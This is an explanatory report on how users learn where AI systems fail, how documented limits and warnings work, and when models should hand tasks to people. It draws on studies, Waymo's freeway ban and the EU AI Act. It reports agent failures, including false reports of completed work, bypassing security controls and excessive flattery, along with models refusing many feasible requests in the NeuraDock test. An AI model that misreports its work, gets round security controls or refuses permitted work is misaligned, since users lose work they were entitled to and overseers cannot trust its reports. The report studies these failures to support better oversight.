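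In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) also found that people responded modestly to errors. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

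If participants had expected the tool's success rate to stay the same and had not minded risk, their bids would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 cents after one failure to 25 cents after five. They fell by only 6 cents. Slow learning is one explanation, but participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their bids partly reflected how well they expected to write them.

Anthis and colleagues expected people to lose more trust when the tool failed on the simplest diagrams than when it failed on the most complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that users respond to how clearly they can see what a tool can and can't do, as well as to whether its failures match their expectations. People rely on calculators, for example, even though a calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's.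 If so, users can work with a strange pattern of failures when they can see the pattern, although the experiment did not vary how clear the pattern was.

### Learning where a system fails

Users can learn a strange but regular pattern of errors through practice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player could accept its verdict or override it. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and overriding earned nothing. Players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong.

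Players gradually got closer to the best possible score. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began overriding Marvin on small red circles. The player then lost several times on small blue circles before overriding Marvin on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the player worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of the player's wrong decisions came before about round 45.

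Players did worse when the boundary was more complex. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules. Boundaries were also harder to learn when Marvin failed on only some of the objects that fitted the rule. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

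A system's failures can also look random because the user can't see what causes them. Oracle, for example, treats empty text as a missing value, while PostgreSQL treats the two as different. If the agent mishandles that difference, it will fail on programs that depend on it. An engineer who sorts programs by department would see failures scattered across the company and could miss that the failing programs all depend on how empty text is handled.

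Practice is less effective when the system and its surroundings are complicated. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants played a small battle in the video game StarCraft II and could give an AI control of some of their soldiers. The researchers had built the AI to fail in about a third of the attack waves, under conditions such as when an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the number of soldiers was odd.

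Players' understanding of the AI and their scores did not improve significantly until the researchers gave them detailed explanations of its behaviour. Some players dismissed the AI as terrible after a few failures. Others thought it was "scared of the big enemies", or rejected correct explanations because no human would fail in that way. After the explanations, many players understood the AI well enough to position their soldiers to avoid the conditions that made it fail.

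Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a complex and more capable one, though the project they draw on did not compare two such systems directly. Their suggestion fits Bansal and colleagues' results. Which AI is the better partner also depends on how much their abilities differ, since a very predictable agent that could convert only a tenth of the company's programs would leave the engineer with most of the work.

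The same project shows why watching a system succeed can be misleading. The researchers trained an AI to play Amidar, an old arcade game, and it appeared to dodge enemies skilfully. But its score collapsed when they removed the enemies or moved the player to another part of the board. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and watching it only in those situations would not have revealed this.

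### Updates that undo what users have learned

A user who has learned which cases a system gets wrong can lose that benefit when the developer changes the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with the same game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Players completed 150 rounds, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update only removed errors, while for others it also introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly.

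Players did better after an update that only removed errors. But when the update introduced new errors, they did worse than players whose version of Marvin never improved, because they had to learn again when Marvin was likely to be wrong.

In the game, a player who keeps relying on old beliefs about Marvin's errors after an update can lose nearly all their income, even if the update makes Marvin more accurate. Suppose Marvin is wrong about all blue squares, which make up 20% of the objects. A player who knows this accepts the other 80% of verdicts and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. An update then raises accuracy to 85%, but all the errors are now on other objects. If the player still overrides Marvin on blue squares and accepts everything else, each 100 objects bring 65 correct verdicts and 15 wrong ones. The player earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, or 0.2 cents per object.

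Updating a classifier can introduce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The new model had a higher AUROC in all six comparisons, but it got right only 40% to 76% of the cases the old model had got right. These were small classifiers with a very large increase in training data, so the figures may not apply to updates of language models.

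A developer can reduce the problem by penalizing the new model during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, a modest penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but very high compatibility could reduce performance noticeably. If the developer of the migration agent doesn't do this, the engineer can keep a set of programs that the old version converted correctly and test the new version on them before relying on it.

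### Failures that users miss or forget

The experiments with Marvin and the scripted assistant gave people immediate, reliable feedback. People who delegate real work often have to find the model's errors themselves and then remember them.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 experienced users of AI agents, nearly half of them software engineers. When the researchers asked about a time when an agent had not met their expectations, only 36 users described a specific failure of the kind under study. Together, these 36 mentioned 14 of the 23 types of failure that the researchers had identified from online posts.

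The researchers then showed each participant written examples of five types of failure. For each of the 23 types, at least one participant who saw an example reported having experienced it. Of the 16 people who saw an example of excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, although no one had mentioned it unprompted. A user who relies on memory to decide what to delegate may therefore overlook failures they have already seen.

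Participants also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious types tended to be rated harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Bypassing a security control, for example, was rated both serious and hard to notice. In one of the online posts, a user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all.

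These ratings are opinions, and the researchers did not test how often people noticed failures. People can't report failures they never discovered, so the study may undercount hidden failures. It covers failures in how agents carry out work, such as ignoring instructions or giving false reports, but not cases where an agent lacked the skill.

Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and were more willing to keep delegating than those who had only read about it. They may have become complacent, or they may have learned to cope. One participant, for example, had started reading the list of changes to each file instead of relying on the agent's summary.

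Serious errors can also be rare enough to escape occasional checks. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a set of simulated editing jobs in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each job used pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, the model split a charity's accounts into files by expense type, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so the researchers measured damage by comparing the final document with the original.

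After 20 edits, the three leading models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. About 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each reduced a document's score by at least 10 points, while in other round trips the models made almost no mistakes.

This pattern makes it hard to learn from spot checks. If one round trip out of ten causes most of the damage, a user who reviews the changes from two chosen at random has an 80% chance of missing it. The leading models also tended to corrupt content instead of deleting it, and a wrong figure in a set of accounts is probably harder to spot than a missing page.

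Early results were also a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, 6.5% of jobs had a sudden large drop within the first two edits, but 38% had one by the end. A user who judged it on a short trial would usually see no serious problem.

Success in one field was an equally unreliable guide to others. Python code was the only field in which most models preserved at least 98% of the content after 20 edits, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. A programmer who judged these models by their work on Python would have expected far too much of them in other fields.

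No people took part in the simulation, so it doesn't show how many errors a careful user would have caught. In the main test, the models also had no tools for editing files. Giving four GPT models a basic set of tools made their results slightly worse, but a better-designed agent might do better.

Newer models are also more capable than the ones in the test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did work at least as good as a paid professional's on 4.17% of whole freelance-style projects, while the later Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. That measure doesn't count hidden damage to documents, but the increase suggests that current models would do better on DELEGATE-52 too.

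As models improve, their remaining failures can become harder for users to learn about. In Laban and colleagues' test, the stronger models had their first large failure later, and fewer of their jobs had one at all. This is good for users overall, but it also means they see more successes and have fewer failures to learn from before something goes badly wrong.

### What users can learn from experience

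Users can learn which tasks not to give a model if the model stays the same, they find out about its errors, and its failures follow a pattern they can recognise. The engineer can create some of these conditions. Keeping the same version of the agent throughout the migration means that what the engineer has learned about it still applies. Comparing each rewritten program's results with Oracle's exposes errors, and recording which features the failed programs share may reveal a pattern.

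The record should cover each kind of program separately, because success with report programs is weak evidence that the agent can write payroll programs. It should also be fairly long. An agent that fails on 10% of payroll programs at random has about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, and a 4% chance of getting 30 right. Thirty successes in a row would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but ten would not.

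Few users will collect that much evidence for every kind of task. The developer can supply some of it, having seen many more results than any one user. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes describing in writing the groups of cases where a system tends to fail. For a kind of program with only a handful of examples, such as the year-end tax calculation, the engineer can't learn the agent's failure rate before the migration ends and has to check every result.

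## How documented limits work and where they fall short

A developer can document where its model fails so that users don't each have to find out for themselves. In experiments, general warnings that a model can make mistakes have had little consistent effect on users. Descriptions of specific weaknesses seem more useful, but they have clearly helped only on some tasks.

A written limit prevents a mistake only if five things happen. The developer has to test the model on the relevant kind of task and write down the result. The user then has to read it, recognise that their task is of that kind, and do something different as a result. If each step works 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the limit will change the user's decision in only 59% of the cases where it should (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

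The engineer could run into trouble with Oracle's unusual handling of empty text at any of these steps. The developer may never have tested the migration agent on programs that depend on this behavior. If the developer has, the warning may be on page 80 of a document that the engineer never opens. An engineer who does read the warning still has to work out which of the company's programs it applies to, then find another way to convert them.

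### From model cards to one-line warnings

A model card is a short document about one model. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who proposed the format in 2019, wanted it to list the model's intended uses, the uses outside its scope, and its measured performance for different groups of people and under different conditions. The separate performance figures for each group and condition are the most useful part of the card for finding the limits of the model's competence.

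A system card describes a model and the software and safeguards around it. The leading AI developers publish one with most major releases, and some cards are more than 100 pages long. Much of their content is benchmark averages and tests for dangerous behaviour, so an engineer could read a whole card without learning how often the agent converts a payroll program correctly.

Instructions for use can be more specific because they belong to a product with a stated purpose. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the documents behind NeuraDock Agent, an assistant for analysing electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The hardware profile lists seven electrodes, all towards the back of the head, so anyone who wants to study activity at the front can see that the device won't record it.

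At the other extreme, ChatGPT shows its users one line: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It is always in view, so users are more likely to read it than a system card. But it applies equally to every answer, so, like the agent that reports 80% confidence for every program, it doesn't help users tell good answers from bad ones. At most, it can remind them to check where a mistake would be serious.

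### Whether general warnings change behaviour

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested that warning on 186 medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

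This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The margin of error is so wide that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds that a student would change their mind. The students also took so little of the advice that a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it by much. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial couldn't show whether the warning helped students reject bad advice in particular.

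A larger experiment found a benefit on one task but not on another. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard reasoning questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

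On the reasoning questions, the researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Without the reminder, people followed good advice 66% of the time and bad advice 56% of the time. With it, they followed good advice 71% of the time and bad advice 44% of the time. The improvement in the ratio of good to bad advice followed was barely statistically significant. On the jars, the reminder did not significantly improve that ratio.

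Most participants finished in about ten minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last. Bo and colleagues warn that users may develop alarm fatigue, learning to ignore a message that appears every time. An engineer who sees the same reminder on 224 programs would probably stop reading it long before the last one.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a survey of 115 people in which medical disclaimers also had mixed results. Depending on the conversation, 50% to 89% of respondents would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and 41% to about 88% would when there wasn't. The conversations also differed in topic, tone and accuracy, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

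Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this field and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. Links to sources did better at reducing reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The researchers also note that most studies record only whether people relied on an answer, so the results can't show whether someone ignored a warning or took it seriously but failed to find the error.

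General training doesn't fully protect people either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those offered deliberately flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse than those offered sound ones. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

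### Telling users where a system fails

A more specific warning names the kind of case a system gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested such warnings with 225 people, who picked out fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. For each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers plus a description of the AI's weakness on each item where it applied.

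The researchers scripted the AI's answers. Each person received 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. A typical description shown to the user gave the model's accuracy on that type of item as 20%.

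People who saw the AI's answers and the descriptions did better than people working alone on hotel reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, allowing for chance) and on birds (by up to 16 points). They did no better on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time.

More importantly, overall accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks between people who saw the AI's answers with descriptions and people who saw them without. The experiment therefore doesn't show that descriptions improve overall accuracy, though with about 25 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

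The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people working alone, because they accepted the AI's mistakes. People who also saw the descriptions did not do worse.

On hotel reviews, the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on the groups where the AI was weak. People working alone were right only about 56% of the time, so those who relied on their own judgment when the AI was probably wrong would still often have made mistakes. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who chose the opposite of an AI that was 20% accurate would have been right 80% of the time. The descriptions might have worked better if they had told people to do that. The researchers recommend descriptions that tell users how to override the AI as well as when.

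The paper attributes much of the gain on hotel reviews to a side effect, in which people trusted the AI more on ordinary items once they knew where it was weak. But the paper reports no significant difference on those items between people who saw descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers.

The experiment also made two of the five steps easier than usual. Each description appeared beside the item it applied to, so participants did not have to find it or recognise that it was relevant. A migration tool could do something similar by searching each program for comparisons with empty text and placing a warning beside the ones it finds, whereas a sentence in a manual would leave that search to the engineer.

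### Limits in driving automation

Carmakers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. California's legal definition, which appears in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), covers area, type of road, speed, weather, time of day and other constraints.

The car's level of automation determines whether the driver or the system has to keep it within its domain. The standard scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly, and the driver often has to know where the system should be used. At Level 3, the system has to detect that it is about to leave its domain and signal the driver to take over. At Level 4, it also has to bring the car to a safe state if nobody takes over.

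Relying on drivers to observe a system's limits can fail even when the maker has documented them. In 2016, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a truck crossing the highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design had allowed him to use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

A robotaxi may have no driver to keep it within its limits. When a Waymo car meets conditions outside those limits, its software is supposed to bring it to what Waymo calls a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over. If a trained driver is on board, the software also alerts the driver, who may take over. Both responses depend on the software detecting that the car is outside those limits.

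To get a permit, a company must also tell the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) its cars' domain and any common conditions in which they could not operate. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) would require 50,000 miles of driverless testing within that domain in the state.

The operating domain Waymo filed covers all road types, including freeways, at all speed limits and times of day, and in rain and fog. It excludes widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo doesn't mention construction zones, though it may restrict its cars around "certain road features". A construction closure on a dry freeway therefore meets all the listed conditions.

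On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Another car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

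This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company then stopped freeway driving everywhere else too. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The DMV's limit is much easier to apply than a rule about construction zones. Software can use a map to avoid freeways, but a crew can close a lane overnight, so software may have to recognize a new construction zone from its cones and signs. The ban greatly reduces coverage, since it also rules out all the freeway trips that would have gone well, and it doesn't apply to construction zones on city streets.

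A company can set the same kind of limit on an agent. If the engineer finds that the migration agent keeps making a mistake it can't detect, they can remove its access to payroll. That would block some conversions the agent would have got right, but it wouldn't depend on the agent recognising the difficult ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to document the systems' limits. Under Article 13, providers must supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. The instructions must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

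Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice unexpected behaviour, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

The two articles address most of the steps from testing a model to changing someone's decision. But Article 13 doesn't cover weaknesses that nobody has found or could have foreseen. Article 14 requires conditions that make good oversight possible, and sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The experiments with warnings and descriptions suggest that informed people can still miss many errors.

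An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A database migration agent would normally fall into neither group, so these articles would not require its developer to tell the engineer about empty text.

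### Why a general-purpose model has no complete list

Waymo's list of conditions did not single out construction closures, even though a robotaxi does only one kind of work. People can give a general-purpose model almost any task they can describe. If its developer sorted tasks by ten features, such as programming language and job length, with three possible values for each, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, kinds of task. Testing each kind 30 times, the number suggested earlier for payroll programs, would take nearly 1.8 million runs.

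The results would also go out of date whenever the developer updated the model or a customer connected different tools to it. Developers can't always fix a known weakness instead of documenting it, because fixing one problem can cause others.

Even if a developer could write a complete list of a model's failures, few people would read it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* recommends keeping descriptions simple and limiting them to failures that are common or serious, because people ignore alerts that appear too often. A list that follows this advice will leave out many rare failures.

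It may be more practical to list the tasks the developer has tested and treat everything else as unknown. The migration agent's developer could publish a success rate for each tested feature of Oracle's language, and software could then send the engineer every program that uses an untested one. The entries would have to be narrow, because one as broad as "freeways" can include situations in which the system regularly fails.

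### Giving the limits to the model

A developer can also give the documentation to the model, so that the model rather than the user compares each request with the written limits. NeuraDock Agent works this way. Ordinary software analyses an EEG recording, and a language model answers questions about it. The model receives a summary of the results, along with documents about the electrodes, the available analyses and the conclusions the data can support.

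Xu and colleagues wrote 36 questions to test whether documentation helped models judge which requests a system could support. Two models, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.6, answered each question with four different amounts of documentation. The models had to decide whether the system supported the request, supported it with conditions, could not support it, or did not yet have the software for it. An answer counted as fully correct if it made the right decision, gave at least two-thirds of the required facts and contained none of the false claims on a prepared list.

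| Documents supplied | Right decision | Fully correct answer | Feasible requests rejected | Infeasible requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 26% | 20 of 34 | 0 of 38 |
| Electrodes | 71% | 46% | 12 of 34 | 0 of 38 |
| Electrodes and software | 76% | 68% | 8 of 34 | 1 of 38 |
| All documents | 79% | 67% | 6 of 34 | 1 of 38 |

The main benefit of the documents was that the models refused fewer feasible requests. Without documents, the models accepted no infeasible requests but refused 59% of the feasible ones. With all the documents, they refused 18% of the feasible ones. The paper reports these rates as 27.8% and 8.3%, which makes the problem look smaller because those percentages are shares of all 72 answers.

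Xu and colleagues suggest supplying only the documents relevant to each question, partly because the models gave one fewer fully correct answer with the full set than with just the electrode and software documents. A difference of one answer is hardly evidence that the extra documents did harm. Even with all the documents, the models still made 15 wrong decisions, and in seven of these they approved without conditions a request that needed a caveat.

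The test was small, and the company that makes the system wrote both the questions and the scoring rules. Independent reviewers had not finished rating the answers when the paper appeared. Decisions were better with all the documents than with none, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen and fell just short of significance for Kimi.

If the model is given the documents, the user doesn't need to read them, but someone still has to discover the limits first. When Xu and colleagues simulated an electrode whose signal went flat for 1 to 15 seconds, NeuraDock's quality check missed it every time. No document could have listed that weakness before someone ran the test.

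Even a short warning can help when the model receives it. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* describes a study that used 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a disease. Chatbots often described the invented conditions as if they were real, but adding a one-line warning to the prompt greatly reduced these errors.

Models may make better use of facts about their equipment than of facts about their own skill. In Wang's MIRROR study, showing models their accuracy scores hardly helped them decide when to work alone. A model can check a list to see whether an electrode exists, but a model told that it scores 60% in a subject must still judge whether it will get this particular task wrong and whether the risk is worth taking.

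Software can enforce a limit that is clear enough. NeuraDock's language model can select only from analyses that people have already reviewed, so it can't run any other analysis, even if it wrongly tells a user that one is available. The migration agent's developer could both give the agent a document on empty text and have software hold back every program that depends on empty text until someone has compared the program's results with Oracle's.

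## What happens when a model hands a task to a person

When software holds back a program or the agent declines it, someone else usually has to do the work. The handoff is worthwhile only if that person outperforms the model by enough to justify the time it takes. In experiments, people often struggled with the same cases as the model, and their accuracy also depended on the information the system gave them and which cases it sent.

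### When a handoff is worth making

A fixed confidence threshold like Chow's doesn't depend on who receives the rejected cases. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the model also learns how reliable the person is on each kind of case. In one of their examples, a model detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is inaccurate on a form that lacks the usual pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient may be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

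Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the best rule compares the two chances of being right. Let p be the model's chance on a particular case, q the person's chance, and c the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the harm a mistake would do. The model should hand the case over when

q − c > p

Suppose the migration agent is 60% sure that it can convert a payroll program correctly, and the only person available is a junior engineer who would be right 55% of the time. The agent should keep the program even if the engineer's time costs nothing. Over 100 such programs, the agent would get 60 right and the engineer 55. If the agent handed off every program on which it was less than 70% sure, all 100 would go to the engineer and five more would fail.

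A database specialist who would be right 80% of the time is a better choice if c is 0.1, because 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 is more than 0.6. If the specialist is so busy that c is 0.25, the figure falls to 0.55, so the agent should keep the program.

The rule can also use the earlier values, where a correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −L. If the person's time is worth t in the same units, a handoff is worthwhile when q − p exceeds t/(1 + L). With t at 0.5, the person has to be 33 percentage points more likely than the agent to be right when L is 0.5, but only 5 points more likely when L is 9. An engineer who can't undo mistakes should therefore call in a specialist for a much smaller advantage than an engineer who can.

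This rule only picks the better of two options. With L at 9, the earlier threshold for going ahead was 90%, so neither the agent at 60% nor the junior engineer at 55% should convert the program if the program can stay on Oracle for now. Madras and colleagues assume that someone must eventually decide every case, which is true of a patient with a suspicious mole but not of every program in a migration.

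Mozannar and Sontag train a model to hand cases to an expert by treating "defer" as one more answer it can give. The training data includes both the correct answer and the expert's answer for each case. Training rewards the correct answer on every case but rewards deferring only on cases the expert got right.

A limited model can specialise if it learns to do the task and to defer at the same time. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on all the cases would probably do badly on both groups. If its training takes the expert into account, it can concentrate on the smaller group and defer the rest.

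The method needs a record of how well people did on similar cases, and few companies have such a record for converting Oracle programs. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many people could replace data from one person, because people tend to make similar mistakes. They also point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often for that group.

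### Evidence from hospitals

The closest clinical evidence comes from a simpler arrangement, in which AI handles some chest X-rays by itself. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* describes a recent study of more than half a million real cases, in which the AI handled 54.8% by itself. Across the studies reviewed, this share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some studies included ordinary patients and others included groups with an unusually high risk of disease.

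The AI systems caught 97.8% of abnormal X-rays on average, while published figures for radiologists range from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the type of disease. The comparison is rough, since it draws on different studies, and a system can catch more disease just by flagging more healthy patients. The figures also don't show how well radiologists and the AI would each do on the cases the AI hands over, which is the most important information for the deferral rule.

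A broader review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, found only one randomised trial among 21 studies. Eighteen used existing records, and none measured whether patients did better.

A person can also defer to a model. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* includes a scenario in which the AI decides the cases that the radiologist has marked as uncertain. Again, this helps only if the AI is more accurate than the radiologist on those cases.

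### When people and models find the same cases hard

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested how well people handle the cases a model passes to them. Their system checked photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti for animals and deferred the images whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range, about 1% of the total. The researchers estimated that this would cut the work of checking a month's images from about 302 hours to at most 3.

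The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images. Each image came with one of four messages: nothing about the AI, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. Each person saw 20 images with each message. The table shows how often people were right. The figures for images with a prediction are calculated from the paper's averages.

| | No prediction shown | Prediction shown |
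|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI had deferred | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Told that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The note about deferral raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on its own. Bondi and colleagues think it may have led people to concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people spent on each image.

Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because it misled them more than it helped them. Without the deferral note, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model had misclassified. People followed the prediction more often when they were unsure.

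The size of this harm depends on how often the model is right, and the researchers had chosen the 80 images so that it was right on half of them. Since showing the prediction gains 5.1 points when the model is right and loses 8.7 when it is wrong, it does harm unless the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred images. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images the system deferred, so the loss across them would have been less than one point.

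The more serious problem for handoffs is that people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same images. When people did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. If those rates held for all the images the system deferred, people would have been right about 60% of the time, only 2 percentage points better than the model.

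A person's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases a model hands over. Individual volunteers who had labelled a broader set of these images were right about 96% of the time. An engineer who usually converts Oracle programs correctly may do much worse on the few that the agent fails to convert.

Handoffs should be more useful when the person has information the model lacks. People and the model were looking at the same blurry photograph, so they had similar reasons to fail. If an agent is stuck because it doesn't know a company's overtime rules, an engineer who knows them could easily succeed.

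Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific findings will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with different levels of expertise. They gave the same test to two experts who worked with the Serengeti images. Both did better when told that the AI had deferred, but the messages otherwise affected them somewhat differently.

### How the choice of cases affects people

The deferral rule assumes that q depends only on the person and the case, but people's accuracy also depends on the other cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first showed that deferral systems tend to send people a lopsided mix of cases. They trained three systems on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the cases with a collapsed lung.

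The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group received equal numbers of each, while the other groups received nine of one kind for every one of the other. People correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when the mix was even and 62% when nearly all the galaxies were smooth. Accuracy on galaxies that were not smooth also fell as those became more common.

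Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix of answers and began to doubt their own correct ones, as students may do after choosing "B" five times in a row. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. This explanation came from an exploratory analysis. The participants were not astronomers and never learned whether their answers were right.

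Pesenti and colleagues recommend telling people that the cases they are handed may be lopsided. For example, if the agent hands over 40 programs that all mishandle empty text, a note saying so could stop the engineer from doubting the same correct diagnosis 40 times.

### What users do after a model abstains

A model often abstains without passing the task to anyone in particular, so the user has to decide what to do. Two studies published in 2026 found that abstentions did not increase users' trust in the answers the model still gave, although one found that abstentions kept some confident users willing to take advice.

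Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. The AI advised one group on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

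The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 with the highest self-ratings, acceptance was 38.2% if the AI had always advised and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among the rest, it was 73.4% and 68.1% respectively, a fall that was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups' reactions was significant. The two changes roughly cancel in the overall average, so a company that looked only at that figure would conclude that abstaining made no difference.

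Abstentions helped confident users mostly by preventing a decline in their acceptance of advice. When these users' first answers were wrong and they received constant advice, acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later. With abstentions, it rose from 60.6% to 67.2%.

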